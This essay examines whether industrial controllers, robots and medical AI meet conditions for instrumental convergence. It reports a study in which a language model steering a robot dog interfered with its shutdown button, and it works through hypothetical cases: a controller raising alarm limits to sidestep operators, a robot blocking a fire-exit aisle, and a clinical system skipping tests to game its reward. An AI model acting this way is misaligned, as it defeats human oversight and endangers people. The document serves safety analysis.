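### Interlocks and independent safety systems

Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits constrained the Yokkaichi controller, the existing alarms stayed active, and operators could stop it and return to conventional control. The plant also kept its interlocks, which are safety mechanisms, separate from the controller, that block an action or stop a process when set conditions are met. An interlock might prevent a pump from starting until a certain valve is open. Yokogawa also lists safety instrumented systems, emergency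 shutoff devices and fire protection, which work alongside the control system to prevent accidents.

These devices bear on instrumental convergence because they don't depend on the controller's objective. An interlock that cuts off the steam at a certain pressure will do so even if higher pressure would serve that objective in a way nobody foresaw. But an interlock responds only to the conditions its designers chose, usually physical ones. One could stop the tank controller from overfilling the tank, but it would not react if the controller used more than its share of the plant's steam while every reading stayed within range.

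### How common learned control is

Yokkaichi is unusual. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) found very few studies that deployed reinforcement learning on real industrial energy systems. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports that most research on reinforcement learning for connected devices is done only in simulation. It also cites two surveys, covering smart factories among other settings, in which deployment remained a major challenge. These reviews cover published research, so they may miss controllers that companies use but haven't written about.

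Often there is also little to gain from learning. Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, point out that model-based control often performs well enough with an approximate model. They propose a test that engineers can run before they train anything. It simulates an ordinary predictive controller and an ideal one that knows every future disturbance. If the ideal controller does hardly any better, learning has little to offer. If it does much better, the test examines whether the model's errors are noise or follow a pattern a learning system could pick up. The Yokkaichi project predates this test, but its column looks like a good candidate for learning, because experienced operators could steady it by hand where automatic methods had failed.

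Many learned controllers incorporate the older methods. Bloor and colleagues describe research that uses reinforcement learning to tune a PID controller. They also describe a two-layer design in which a learned controller sets economic schedules and a predictive controller below it enforces the limits.

Vendors are nevertheless turning learned control into an ordinary product. In October 2025, *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, 2025) reported the companies' announcement that several coordinated controllers, trained with the algorithm used at Yokkaichi, were running a gas treatment unit at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. In initial results, still under evaluation, the unit used 10–15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% less electricity. According to Yokogawa's announcement of CENTUM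 R7.02 (2026), this new version of its main plant control system, on sale since November 19, 2026, supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard.

### The two kinds of controller against the five conditions

| Condition | Model predictive control | The Yokkaichi controller |
|---|---|---|
| Choice by consequences | Met, because it compares predicted trajectories | Met through training, which reinforced valve settings that led to more reward |
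| A wide enough model | Covers levels, flows and stocks in the process | Trained in a simulator of the process |
| Actions that reach far enough | Only the inputs that engineers connect to it | Two valves, within rule-based limits |
| A long enough horizon | The simulated steps, plus whatever the final cost covers | Depends on how training discounted later rewards |
| A net gain under the objective | Yes for a useful reserve, such as the stored unit of water | Possible for a small buffer of liquid, since the level may vary by 5% either way |

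A predictive controller can therefore meet all five conditions for a reserve inside the process, and a learned one may too. But the tank controller can't protect its continued operation, because its model has no variable for the off switch and the pump has no effect on the switch.

The controller can't protect its objective either. If an engineer raises the penalty on pumping between two steps, the controller uses the new penalty the next time it solves the problem. No earlier plan could have guarded against the change, because the problem solved at one step has no term that refers to the cost function used at the next.

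The argument is right that more computing power would help. Longer simulations take more computation, and Reiter and colleagues say that the available computing resources typically limit the horizon. But a model of a distillation column does not include the computer that runs the model.

The learned controller is a less clear case. As Reiter and colleagues explain, reinforcement learning produces a function that turns the state directly into an action, so there may be no written plan to inspect. The companies' accounts of the Yokkaichi project omit the reward function and the discount rate. If the simulator contained no shutdowns, the ambiguity that Krakovna and Kramar's result raises about learned goals applies here too. *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (2025) warns that learning agents in industry might exploit unforeseen aspects of the simulation or the reward, and the operators'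 phone calls show that this controller made moves they had not expected.

However, all those moves only set the positions of two valves. Neither valve could affect the off switch, the rule-based limits or the choice of the next controller, and engineers replaced the first version within months. Whether the argument applies to Yokkaichi therefore depends mainly on what the controller could affect, which an engineer can check from the wiring and access rights without knowing what the controller learned.

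### What would change the verdict

Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute calls the design of the reward function the key to reinforcement learning. One important choice is whether the reward counts plant trips, the automatic shutdowns that safety systems trigger. Suppose a controller can run a column hard, for a profit of 5 per step and a one-in-ten chance of a trip, or gently, for a profit of 4 and no risk. If the reward ignores trips, running hard is better. If the reward subtracts 20 for each trip, running hard averages 5 − 2 = 3 per step, so running gently is better.

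The controller now has an incentive to keep the plant running. Engineers usually want this, because a controller that can only move process valves will normally avoid trips by keeping the process away from danger. The incentive is a problem when the controller can change the measurement without removing the hazard. If one valve cools the pipe around a temperature sensor more than it cools the vessel, opening that valve can prevent the trip and leave the vessel dangerously hot.

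Giving the controller write access to alarm limits would be a larger change. An alarm alerts operators, who then decide what to do. Suppose the loss of 20 comes from operators cutting the feed when the high-pressure alarm sounds, and the controller can set the alarm's pressure limit. The controller could then raise the limit, run the column hard and keep the full 5 per step without the loss. In a predictive controller, the alarm limit would become one of the inputs the solver chooses.

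Such a controller would disable a form of human oversight because doing so improved its score, much as Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off. It could do this without any concept of oversight, as long as its model, or the simulator it trained in, included the alarm limit and the drop in feed that follows an alarm. An interlock with its own fixed threshold would still stop the column at a dangerous pressure, unless the controller could write to that threshold too.

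Plant-wide economic objectives would change what the model covers and how far ahead it predicts. Bloor and colleagues describe schedulers that sit above the basic control layer and adjust set points for economic reasons, using uncertain forecasts of cost and demand. When prices change about as fast as the process responds, these schedulers must account for the long-term consequences of each action. Like the tank's reserve but on a larger scale, such a system might build up stocks of product before electricity becomes expensive.

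A broader objective can also remove a controller's incentive to take shared resources. If engineers score a controller on the profit of one unit, it raises its score by drawing shared steam that another unit needs. If they score it on the profit of the whole plant, the other unit's loss lowers its score. It may still raise its score by shifting costs to suppliers or the local power grid, if its actions can affect them.

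A plant-wide optimizer might also decide when the plant stops for maintenance. Suppose a shutdown costs 10 units of profit now and saves 25 units, spread evenly over the following year. An optimizer with a one-month horizon counts the whole cost but only about 2 units of the savings, so it postpones the shutdown, and does the same the next month. With a horizon of a year or more, it would schedule the shutdown at once. In this case, shortening the horizon to make the optimizer safer would make it keep postponing the shutdown.

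## Does a robot body bring convergent pressures into play?

A robot body mainly affects one of the five conditions, how far a system's actions reach. The learned controller at Yokkaichi could only move two valves. A factory robot can lift a part, drop it on someone or set it down in front of a door, and a mobile robot can travel to a charger or to its own stop button. This reach makes a robot look more like Omohundro's chess machine than a process controller does. The other four conditions depend on what chooses the movements, which can be a fixed program, a learned policy or a general language model.

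### What chooses the movement

Most robots still repeat narrow sequences that people programmed in advance or steer remotely, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). A programmed welding arm stores its path as a list of positions and speeds, and feedback loops move each joint to the next position. The arm represents its joint angles and perhaps the location of the part, but it never compares the outcomes of different paths. The program represents stopping only as a rule, such as "if the stop signal comes on, halt". Some arms do choose by consequences, searching for the quickest path that avoids a collision. That search covers one movement and scores things like time and distance, so switching the arm off afterwards doesn't affect the score.

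A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a learned policy that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* says that usually somebody operates the robot remotely through the task hundreds of times, and developers train a model on the recordings. This training rewards closely matching the human's movements, whatever those movements lead to. If the human operators always drove the robot to its charger when the battery ran low, the policy would learn to do the same without calculating what the charge was for.

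That changes if developers then train the policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each completed task. A robot stopped halfway through a task would get no reward. If such stops happened during training and some of the robot's movements could make them less likely, training would favor those movements. The horizon would still be a single attempt at the task, unless the reward carried over to later attempts.

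A general language model can direct a robot at a higher level. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) describes a Google model that plans a task, estimates progress and calls other programs to carry out the steps. Those programs can include a web search, a VLA or any function a developer has written. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, a later version can also check whether a step has succeeded, suggest corrections and hand work from one robot to another.

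Such a planner looks ahead to the end of the job, and it can represent almost anything that a camera shows or a sentence describes, including the label on a switch. Stopping matters to its plan even if nobody mentions it, because a robot that stops early leaves the job unfinished. The incentive to stay on is weaker when robots can hand over work, because staying on doesn't help the job if another robot will finish it anyway.

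Language models have been poor at moving joints directly. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimated that balancing a four-legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands per second, while the models they tested could issue fewer than one. The researchers removed this handicap by pausing the simulation between commands, but with a simulated arm, the best model still completed only 5.5% of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. Models did much better when they supervised a VLA, although on tasks the VLA could already do, the pair did somewhat worse than the VLA alone. So in a robot that combines the two, an incentive to stay on is more likely to arise in the language model that plans than in the VLA that moves the arm.

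### What robots could do by late 2026

Google DeepMind used this combination in car factories. It released the VLA Gemini Robotics 2.5 on November 10, 2026, and Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) calls it the company's most capable. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes how Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. A reasoning model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robots picked loose metal brackets and packed them into the right containers with a 96% success rate.

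The trial was a proof of concept. Google did not disclose how many attempts it counted, how long they took or how fast the line ran, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If 96% is the rate for a single bracket and errors are independent, all ten brackets in a set would come out right only about two-thirds of the time. Laboratory results varied much more. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox, up from 0% with the earlier model; 75% for moving a hanging mug to a table, up from 29%; and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, up from 0%.

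The planner in the Mercedes-Benz robots followed a whole sequence of work, so its horizon was longer than a single grasp. But the published task involves only brackets and containers. A misplaced bracket is a reliability problem, and it would be evidence of an instrumental subgoal only if misplacing it helped the robot achieve some goal.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model had five practice attempts and kept only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts to fit a part onto a cart that arrived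 by conveyor. Across all the models, only five dishes were placed in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry was put into the washing machine.

A model earned points for results such as the correct sum on an abacus, so these scores measure its skill, not what it would do if someone tried to switch the robot off. The test does show how quickly the most general of the three designs is improving. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks systems on several robot-control benchmarks, and by late November language models held the top two places, ahead of every system built for robots. Playground also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

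Specialized policies may keep an advantage in difficult object handling. In a simulated contest that 新智元 describes in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four leading general models beat specialized robot policies at following instructions and spatial understanding, but all four lost to a specialized policy at tasks like opening doors and pouring. If factories choose robots based on such results, many will probably use a general planner directing a narrow policy.

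### More force without more incentive

Suppose two robot arms run the same picking software, and each makes one bad movement in 10,000. The one that handles one-kilogram boxes might bruise somebody, while the one that handles engine blocks might kill somebody. That difference matters a great deal for safety, but it comes from the weight of the load and the speed of the arm. The software ranks its options the same way on both arms, so the second arm's greater strength adds no incentive to stay on or to acquire anything.

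Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) includes a mild example. Two teams of staff were programming robot dogs to fetch beach balls, and one team told its dog to walk forward at one meter per second for five seconds. The other team's table was less than five meters away, and the dog headed straight for the people sitting there until the organizer grabbed it and switched it off. The team had made an arithmetic mistake, and a collision would not have helped the dog fetch a ball.

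People can also cause harm by giving a robot malicious instructions. Together with Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google DeepMind released a set of tests containing hundreds of harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones. 凤凰网 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of them. This helps protect against misuse, but a robot that refused every such request could still block an aisle because doing so helped it make a legitimate delivery.

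### What a body can reach

Charging is the simplest case of a robot acting to stay in operation. Suppose a delivery robot can make six deliveries on a full battery, and its shift is long enough for ten. Charging takes as long as two deliveries and has to begin before the battery is empty. Starting with a full battery, the robot makes six deliveries if it never charges and eight if it charges once.

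After five trips, the robot has enough power for one more. A planner that looks ahead by the length of two trips will make that last delivery, since charging would fill the whole period. One that looks ahead by the length of four trips will charge, because it can then make two deliveries instead of one. Charging is an instrumental subgoal by Ward and colleagues' test, since a robot with a battery guaranteed to stay full would skip the charger. It is also what the warehouse's operators want the robot to do. Problems could arise if two robots shared a charger and engineers scored each robot separately, because one might then gain by occupying the charger while the other ran out of power.

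A robot that can move objects can also influence people. Suppose a safety scanner halts the delivery robot whenever somebody walks close to it. The robot could make 40 deliveries an hour without interruptions, but people cross its aisle six times an hour, and each halt means one fewer delivery. The robot could block the aisle with empty carts, which would take as long as two deliveries and send people another way.

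| Choice | Deliveries in the first 15 minutes | Deliveries in the first hour |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the aisle open | 8.5 | 34 |
| Block it with carts | 8 | 38 |

Blocking the aisle produces a net gain in deliveries after 20 minutes. A planner that looks an hour ahead and counts only deliveries therefore has an incentive to block it, even if the aisle leads to a fire exit. The planner doesn't need a goal of controlling people, only a model in which carts change where people walk, or training in a simulator where they do. A robot that models people as obstacles appearing at random would predict no benefit from moving the carts. The hide-and-seek players that Carlsmith describes learned to shut their opponents out in a similar way.

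An engineer can remove the robot's incentive to block an aisle by subtracting points when it does, or make blocking impossible by letting it put carts down only in marked bays. The second option is easier to check because no one has to guess how many deliveries a clear aisle is worth.

A fixed arm has less scope for this, but Berman and colleagues regard a stationary arm controlled by a language model as already plausible in laboratory automation and light manufacturing. *Robot-Use Agents* suggests that language-model agents may soon be able to use any robot and any internet-connected device. What such a system can affect depends more on the functions its planner can call than on the arm's reach. For example, the planner of a bolted-down arm can undo a safety stop if developers give it a function that clears safety faults and restarts the motors, but not if its only functions are "pick" and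 "place".

### The robot dog and its stop button

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a technical report from February 2026, describes a case in which being shut down did become part of the problem a robot's controller had to solve. The researchers gave a language model control of a robot dog and told it to patrol a room. The model received images from the dog's camera and issued movement commands. The room had a big red button labeled "DOG SHUTDOWN", and pressing it would shut the robot down on the next action.

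When the model saw a person press the button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical dog and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made the interference less common in simulation but did not eliminate it. With only ten physical trials, the true rate for the physical dog could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, which is too wide a range to tell whether a real body makes interference more or less likely.

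The setup met the conditions that most factory robots do not meet. The model planned towards a goal, and it learned from the camera and the label that a stop was coming. Stopping would leave the patrol unfinished, and the model had some means of affecting the shutdown, so the task created an incentive to interfere. It is harder to establish whether the model interfered because of that incentive. Researchers disagree about why models resist shutdown, and Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes one non-robotic case to a misguided attempt to finish the task. Researchers could test this explanation with the dog by guaranteeing that a second dog would complete the patrol and seeing whether the interference stopped.

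The robot's body explains little of the result. Palisade had already reported language-model agents resisting shutdown in purely virtual environments. The dog's camera let the model see the button press, but a text message announcing the shutdown could have given it the same information.

### A hardwired stop

In a typical factory cell, a fence surrounds the robot arm and the emergency stop is part of a separate safety circuit. Pressing the button opens the circuit and cuts power to the motors. The signal bypasses the software that chooses the arm's movements, so the software has no next action in which it could respond. Someone normally has to reset the button by hand before the arm can start again.

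Palisade's robot dog differed from such an arm in two ways. Its controller could recognize the stop button and predict what pressing it would do, and the shutdown depended on something the controller could affect. Replacing the arm's fixed program with a language model would remove the first difference. The model might then have an incentive to keep working and be able to predict what the red button would do. But it could not keep the motors running as long as the safety circuit stayed independent and out of the arm's reach.

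Mobile robots make this separation harder to maintain. A robot that leaves its fenced cell can park in front of a wall-mounted button, much as the delivery robot could block an aisle. A button on the robot itself avoids that problem, but a person has to get close to a moving machine to press it. A radio stop works from a distance, but it protects people as well as the factory circuit does only if the receiver cuts the motor power directly. If the receiver instead sends a message to the planner and relies on the planner to stop the motors, the robot has the same weakness as Palisade's dog.

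## Do diagnostic models, decision support and automated treatment meet the conditions?

Most medical software affects a patient only through a clinician, whereas a factory robot's software moves the arm directly. Some medical programs make a prediction, such as a 70% chance of pneumonia, and others recommend a treatment, which a doctor can accept or refuse. A few, such as automated insulin pumps, act on the patient's body without needing approval each time. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI for sepsis, similarly sorts systems into predictive, prescriptive and control-oriented ones. Each step from prediction to control extends a system's reach, but reach is only one of the five conditions.

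### A classifier has no later state to influence

A diagnostic image classifier takes in a scan and returns a probability for each disease it covers. Developers train it on labeled cases, such as chest X-rays that radiologists have marked as showing pneumonia or not. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, θ, to make the average error as small as possible:

Choose θ to minimize [*L*(*f*(*x*₁; θ), *y*₁) + … + *L*(*f*(*x*ₙ; θ), *y*ₙ)] / *n*

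Here *x* is an image, *y* is its label, *f* is the predicted probability and *L* is the penalty for error. A common penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the right answer. If an X-ray shows pneumonia, the penalty is about 0.22 for a prediction of 80%, 0.51 for 60% and 1.61 for 20%.

The classifier's training problem has no equation that makes each state depend on the previous input, as a predictive controller's problem does. Developers collected all the images before training began, so the answer on one image can't change the next image or its label, and there is no later state for a prediction to improve. The training problem also has no term that depends on whether the classifier stays in service.

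Weighting errors by the harm they do doesn't change this. If a hospital decides that missing a case of pneumonia is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is to flag every scan with a probability of pneumonia above 1/11, or about 9%. The threshold reflects the hospital's judgment about consequences, but the classifier still only matches images to labels.

When a clinician acts on the classifier's result, the clinician, not the classifier, does the planning and uses the prediction as one fact among others. If a doctor prescribes antibiotics because the predicted probability is high, and the patient recovers, the prediction helped cause the recovery. But the training penalty did not depend on the recovery, so training did not favor predictions that lead to recoveries. By the criteria that Ward and colleagues prove, a system can have an incentive to control an outcome only if that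 outcome affects its score.

A predictor can still have large effects. Scientific American described TREWS, a sepsis warning system that about 2,000 staff at five Johns Hopkins sites used in more than 760,000 patient encounters. The results suggested that it led to earlier diagnosis and fewer deaths. The assessment would change if a hospital retrained such a predictor on patients whose care its earlier warnings had altered, because its outputs could then affect its training data.

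A program that ranks predictions also comes closer to planning. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested a system that estimates a sepsis patient's risk of dying in hospital under each of 12 treatment plans for the next four hours, then recommends the plan with the lowest risk. The estimates are ordinary predictions, but the program as a whole selects a treatment by its predicted outcome.

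### Learning to treat sepsis from records

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and, if blood pressure stays too low, add vasopressors, drugs that raise it. More than 40% of patients who reach this stage, called septic shock, die in hospital. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that the right balance between fluids and vasopressors is still disputed.

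In 2018, researchers led from Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, a program that learned a treatment policy by reinforcement learning. It was trained on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. The program divides each stay into four-hour steps. At each step, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states, which are groups of patients with similar measurements. It has 25 treatments to choose from, according to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023).

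The records show how often each treatment led from one state to another. A stay ends in one of two permanent states, death or discharge. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) say in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that they based the reward on survival at 90 days. The learning algorithm, policy iteration, starts with any rule for choosing treatments and calculates the expected reward from each state. It then changes the rule wherever another treatment would give a higher expected reward, and repeats both steps until the rule stops changing.

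Suppose patients in one state can receive either more fluid or a vasopressor. More fluid leads to a stable state 50% of the time and to a worse state otherwise. The vasopressor leads to the stable state 70% of the time. If 90% of patients survive from the stable state and 50% from the worse one, expected survival is 70% with fluid and 78% with the vasopressor, so the policy chooses the vasopressor. The stable state earns no reward of its own, so reaching it is an instrumental subgoal, like storing water in the tank.

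The theorems about shutdown involve a permanent state that the policy tends to avoid. In this model, the corresponding state is the patient's death, and none of the 750 states represents whether the AI Clinician is running. Its policy steers patients towards discharge, after which they no longer need its advice.

Komorowski and colleagues also removed treatments that clinicians had rarely given. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the clinicians in the training data had made the choice the program recommends.

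Designers choose the time horizon of the reward. Komorowski and colleagues chose 90-day survival because treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels in the short term can reduce long-term survival. They add that senior doctors often warn junior ones against "making the numbers look good". *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) compared a reward for survival with one for correcting immediate circulation problems. The short-term reward produced policies closer to what clinicians did.

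Later studies have used very different discount rates. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses four-hour steps and γ = 0.7 to emphasize early effects, so a reward one day later counts about 12% as much as an immediate one. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a model that decides each hour whether to start a second drug, vasopressin. With γ = 0.99, a reward one day later counts about 79% as much. Even with no discounting, these programs would plan only over the patient's condition, because their models contain nothing else.

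### Can past records show that a policy works?

The AI Clinician's published results came entirely from patient records, and critics focused on this. The records can't show what would have happened if doctors had followed the program's choices. The usual remedy, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose actual treatment matched what the program would have chosen, and little or none to the rest.

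This can make a terrible policy look good. Suppose doctors leave 60 mildly ill patients untreated, of whom 57 survive, and treat 40 severely ill patients, of whom 24 survive. Overall survival is 81%. A policy of never treating anyone matches the doctors' decisions only in the 60 mild cases, so its estimated survival is 95%. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) raises this objection and avoids such estimates entirely.

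Jeter and colleagues found the same effect when they tried to reproduce the AI Clinician with a smaller dataset and their own model. In most runs, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the AI Clinician is nothing like that policy, since it gives higher vasopressor doses than doctors do. This shows that the program had not simply learned to withhold treatment, but it doesn't restore much confidence in the score, because a method that can rank giving no drugs above doctors' treatment can also misjudge subtler policies.

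*How Consistent are Clinicians?*, a 2024 paper on sepsis models, reports an earlier suggestion that this kind of learning may favor dangerous treatments for the sickest patients. Common treatments have reliably poor results in these patients, while a rare one may look excellent because the few people who received it happened to survive. A program that recommended the rare treatment for this reason would be making a statistical mistake that could kill a patient but would not give the program more power.

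Sivaraman and colleagues found that a good overall score can also mask weaker performance in some cases. Their system scored higher than the doctors on the records of 6,928 patients, but its advantage fell significantly in some complex cases, such as patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems. In those cases, its estimated value was lower than the doctors', though the difference could be due to chance.

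They then gave six complex written cases to 228 critical-care physicians in the United States. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, against 47.1% for physicians without AI, though this difference could be due to chance. Always following the recommendation would have given an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. Physicians often replaced a poor recommendation with a similar but better plan. But they also chose the exact recommended plan about 19 percentage points more often than unaided physicians, and this increase did not clearly differ between good and poor recommendations. The system's outputs therefore affect treatment to some extent, even though a doctor can refuse them.

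Tests on real patients have lagged behind. Imperial College London registered *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), an observational study of the program running in real time in intensive care, with 64 patients and doctors. The register listed its status as unknown and had no update after February 2023. The 2026 sepsis review found no prospective randomized trials of "AI clinicians". Kalimouttou and colleagues reported that patients whose vasopressin treatment matched their model's rule had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, but this result also came from records. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* described use in real clinical settings as still planned.

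Newer language models have not removed the difficulty. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) also evaluates its policies on past patients. It uses two estimation methods that fail in different ways and treats agreement between them as stronger evidence than either result alone.

### Insulin pumps plan a few hours ahead

Automated insulin delivery is further along the scale because the program acts on the patient directly. People with type 1 diabetes no longer make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A sensor measures their glucose, a program calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* (Adolfsson, Hanas and colleagues, 2024) reports up to 288 dosing decisions a day, or one every five minutes.

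Researchers have tested both PID and model predictive control for the artificial pancreas, according to the review *Coming of age*. *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* describes a model predictive controller. It works like the ones in chemical plants, but it plans insulin doses using a model of how insulin will change the patient's glucose. No dose can be negative or exceed an upper bound for the time of day, and another limit depends on the insulin already active in the body.

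The limit on active insulin matters because a pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered. Suppose a patient's glucose is 10 mmol/L, the target is 6, and one unit of insulin eventually lowers glucose by 2. The patient needs 2 units. If 1.5 units from an earlier dose have yet to take effect, the right dose is 0.5 units, because a further 2 units would lower glucose to 3, which is dangerously low.

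Commercial insulin delivery systems predict glucose over different periods. Adolfsson and colleagues report prediction horizons of 30 minutes for Tandem's Control-IQ, 60 minutes for Omnipod 5 and 2.5 to 4 hours for CamAPS FX. Before giving a correction dose, Medtronic's MiniMed 780G checks whether it would take glucose below 4.4 mmol/L in the next two hours. Their inputs are also narrow. *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro* explains that CamAPS FX starts with the patient's weight and total daily insulin dose, then uses glucose readings to work towards a target.

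Randomized trials provide much better evidence on automated insulin delivery than on sepsis. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes in Pregnancy* (2025) reports a trial that assigned 91 pregnant women to an automated system or standard care. The automated group spent 65.4% of the time in the glucose range recommended for pregnancy, compared with 50.3% for the standard-care group. Two women in the automated group had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, and one had severe low glucose. The standard-care group had one case of ketoacidosis.

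*Tubeless automated insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in children and adults* (Wilmot, Beltrand and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 188 participants. Over 13 weeks, average HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood glucose, fell from 8.1% to 7.2% with the automated system and to 8.0% with injections. Neither group had any severe low glucose or ketoacidosis. The system's maker, Insulet, paid for the trial, and participants knew which treatment they were getting. For type 2 diabetes, *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combines ten trials with 786 participants and finds that automated delivery increased the share of time glucose was in the normal range by about 22 percentage points.

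Most commercial insulin delivery systems still rely on the user to announce meals, according to *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026). The review covers 69 studies of programs that try to detect unannounced meals or compensate for them. Detection typically took 25 to 40 minutes, and much of the evidence came from simulations. MedTech Dive reported that Insulet had tested a system without meal announcements in 24 people with type 2 diabetes and planned to apply for US clearance in 2027. Dropping the announcements removes a human step, but it only requires the controller to infer when someone has eaten.

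The trial results imply that switching off a good insulin system would usually make the patient's glucose worse. If the controller's model included being switched off and its objective counted the patient's glucose afterwards, staying on would raise its score. So the system could meet the net-gain condition because it works well. But like the tank controller, it can neither represent nor affect its off switch, so it has no incentive to stay on.

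### Three medical systems against the five conditions

The table tests each system for one subgoal, its own continued operation.

| Condition | Image classifier | AI Clinician | Predictive insulin controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice by consequences | Not met, because training only matches outputs to labels | Met through expected survival | Met through predicted glucose |
| A wide enough model | Not met: covers the scan | Not met: covers the patient's condition | Not met: covers glucose and insulin |
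| Actions that reach far enough | Not met: a probability | Not met: a dose suggestion for a clinician | Not met: doses within limits |
| A long enough horizon | None, since each case counts by itself | Up to 90 days for the patient, none for the program | Often 30 minutes to 4 hours |
| A net gain under the objective | None | Possible in principle if its advice helps | Possible in principle, since glucose control is better with it on |

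### Levels of autonomy for medical language models

Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, propose a more detailed scale for language models in medicine.

| Level | What the system may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Explain medical facts without advising a particular patient | Say what an MRI scan is |
| L1 | Extract and combine information | List the medicines in a discharge note |
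| L2 | Make a recommendation for a particular patient | Say whether an MRI scan is appropriate |
| L3 | Plan, use other software and prepare actions for approval | Gather earlier results and draft an order for the scan |

These levels describe what a hospital permits a system to do, not how much the system can represent. An insulin controller acts without approval hundreds of times a day, which goes beyond L3, but it models little except glucose and insulin. A language model at L0 can only answer questions, but it can describe hospital budgets, staff rotas and its own replacement. The argument for instrumental convergence gets stronger when a system can represent such a wide range of things and also act, which starts to happen at L3.

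At L3, a clinician still has to approve each draft. Ye and colleagues point out that busy clinicians may accept too many suggestions or ignore them. They also note that many actions by current agents fail because the agents send invalid requests to the record system. They expect later systems to carry out some low-risk steps without individual approval, under rules agreed in advance. These steps could well include routine blood tests.

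### When a system can choose what to measure

A model that orders tests could affect its own reward by choosing when to measure, a difficulty that the AI Clinician and the insulin controller don't have. This could happen with a reward like the one in Kalimouttou and colleagues' vasopressin model, which combines survival in hospital with changes in several measurements, including lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. If nobody measures a value in a given hour, the last one is carried forward. This is harmless in their model because it can only recommend whether to start vasopressin.

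Suppose a similar system could also decide when to test. A patient's last lactate reading was 2 mmol/L, and since then the true value is equally likely to have risen by 2 or fallen by 1. If the system loses a point for each unit the recorded value rises and gains one for each unit it falls, a new test lowers its score by half a point on average. Without a test, the record stays at 2 and the score doesn't change. The system therefore has an incentive to skip tests for patients who are probably getting worse.

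A large enough reward for survival can outweigh that incentive. The test might help doctors treat the patient and raise the chance of survival by 2 percentage points. If survival is worth 100 points, the test adds 2 points on average, and the system should order it. If survival is worth only 10 points, the test adds 0.2, and the system scores higher without it. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) develops a way to estimate a policy's value when rewards are missing for reasons related to the rewards themselves. That could help a hospital detect the problem afterwards, but it wouldn't remove the incentive from a system trained on the uncorrected reward.

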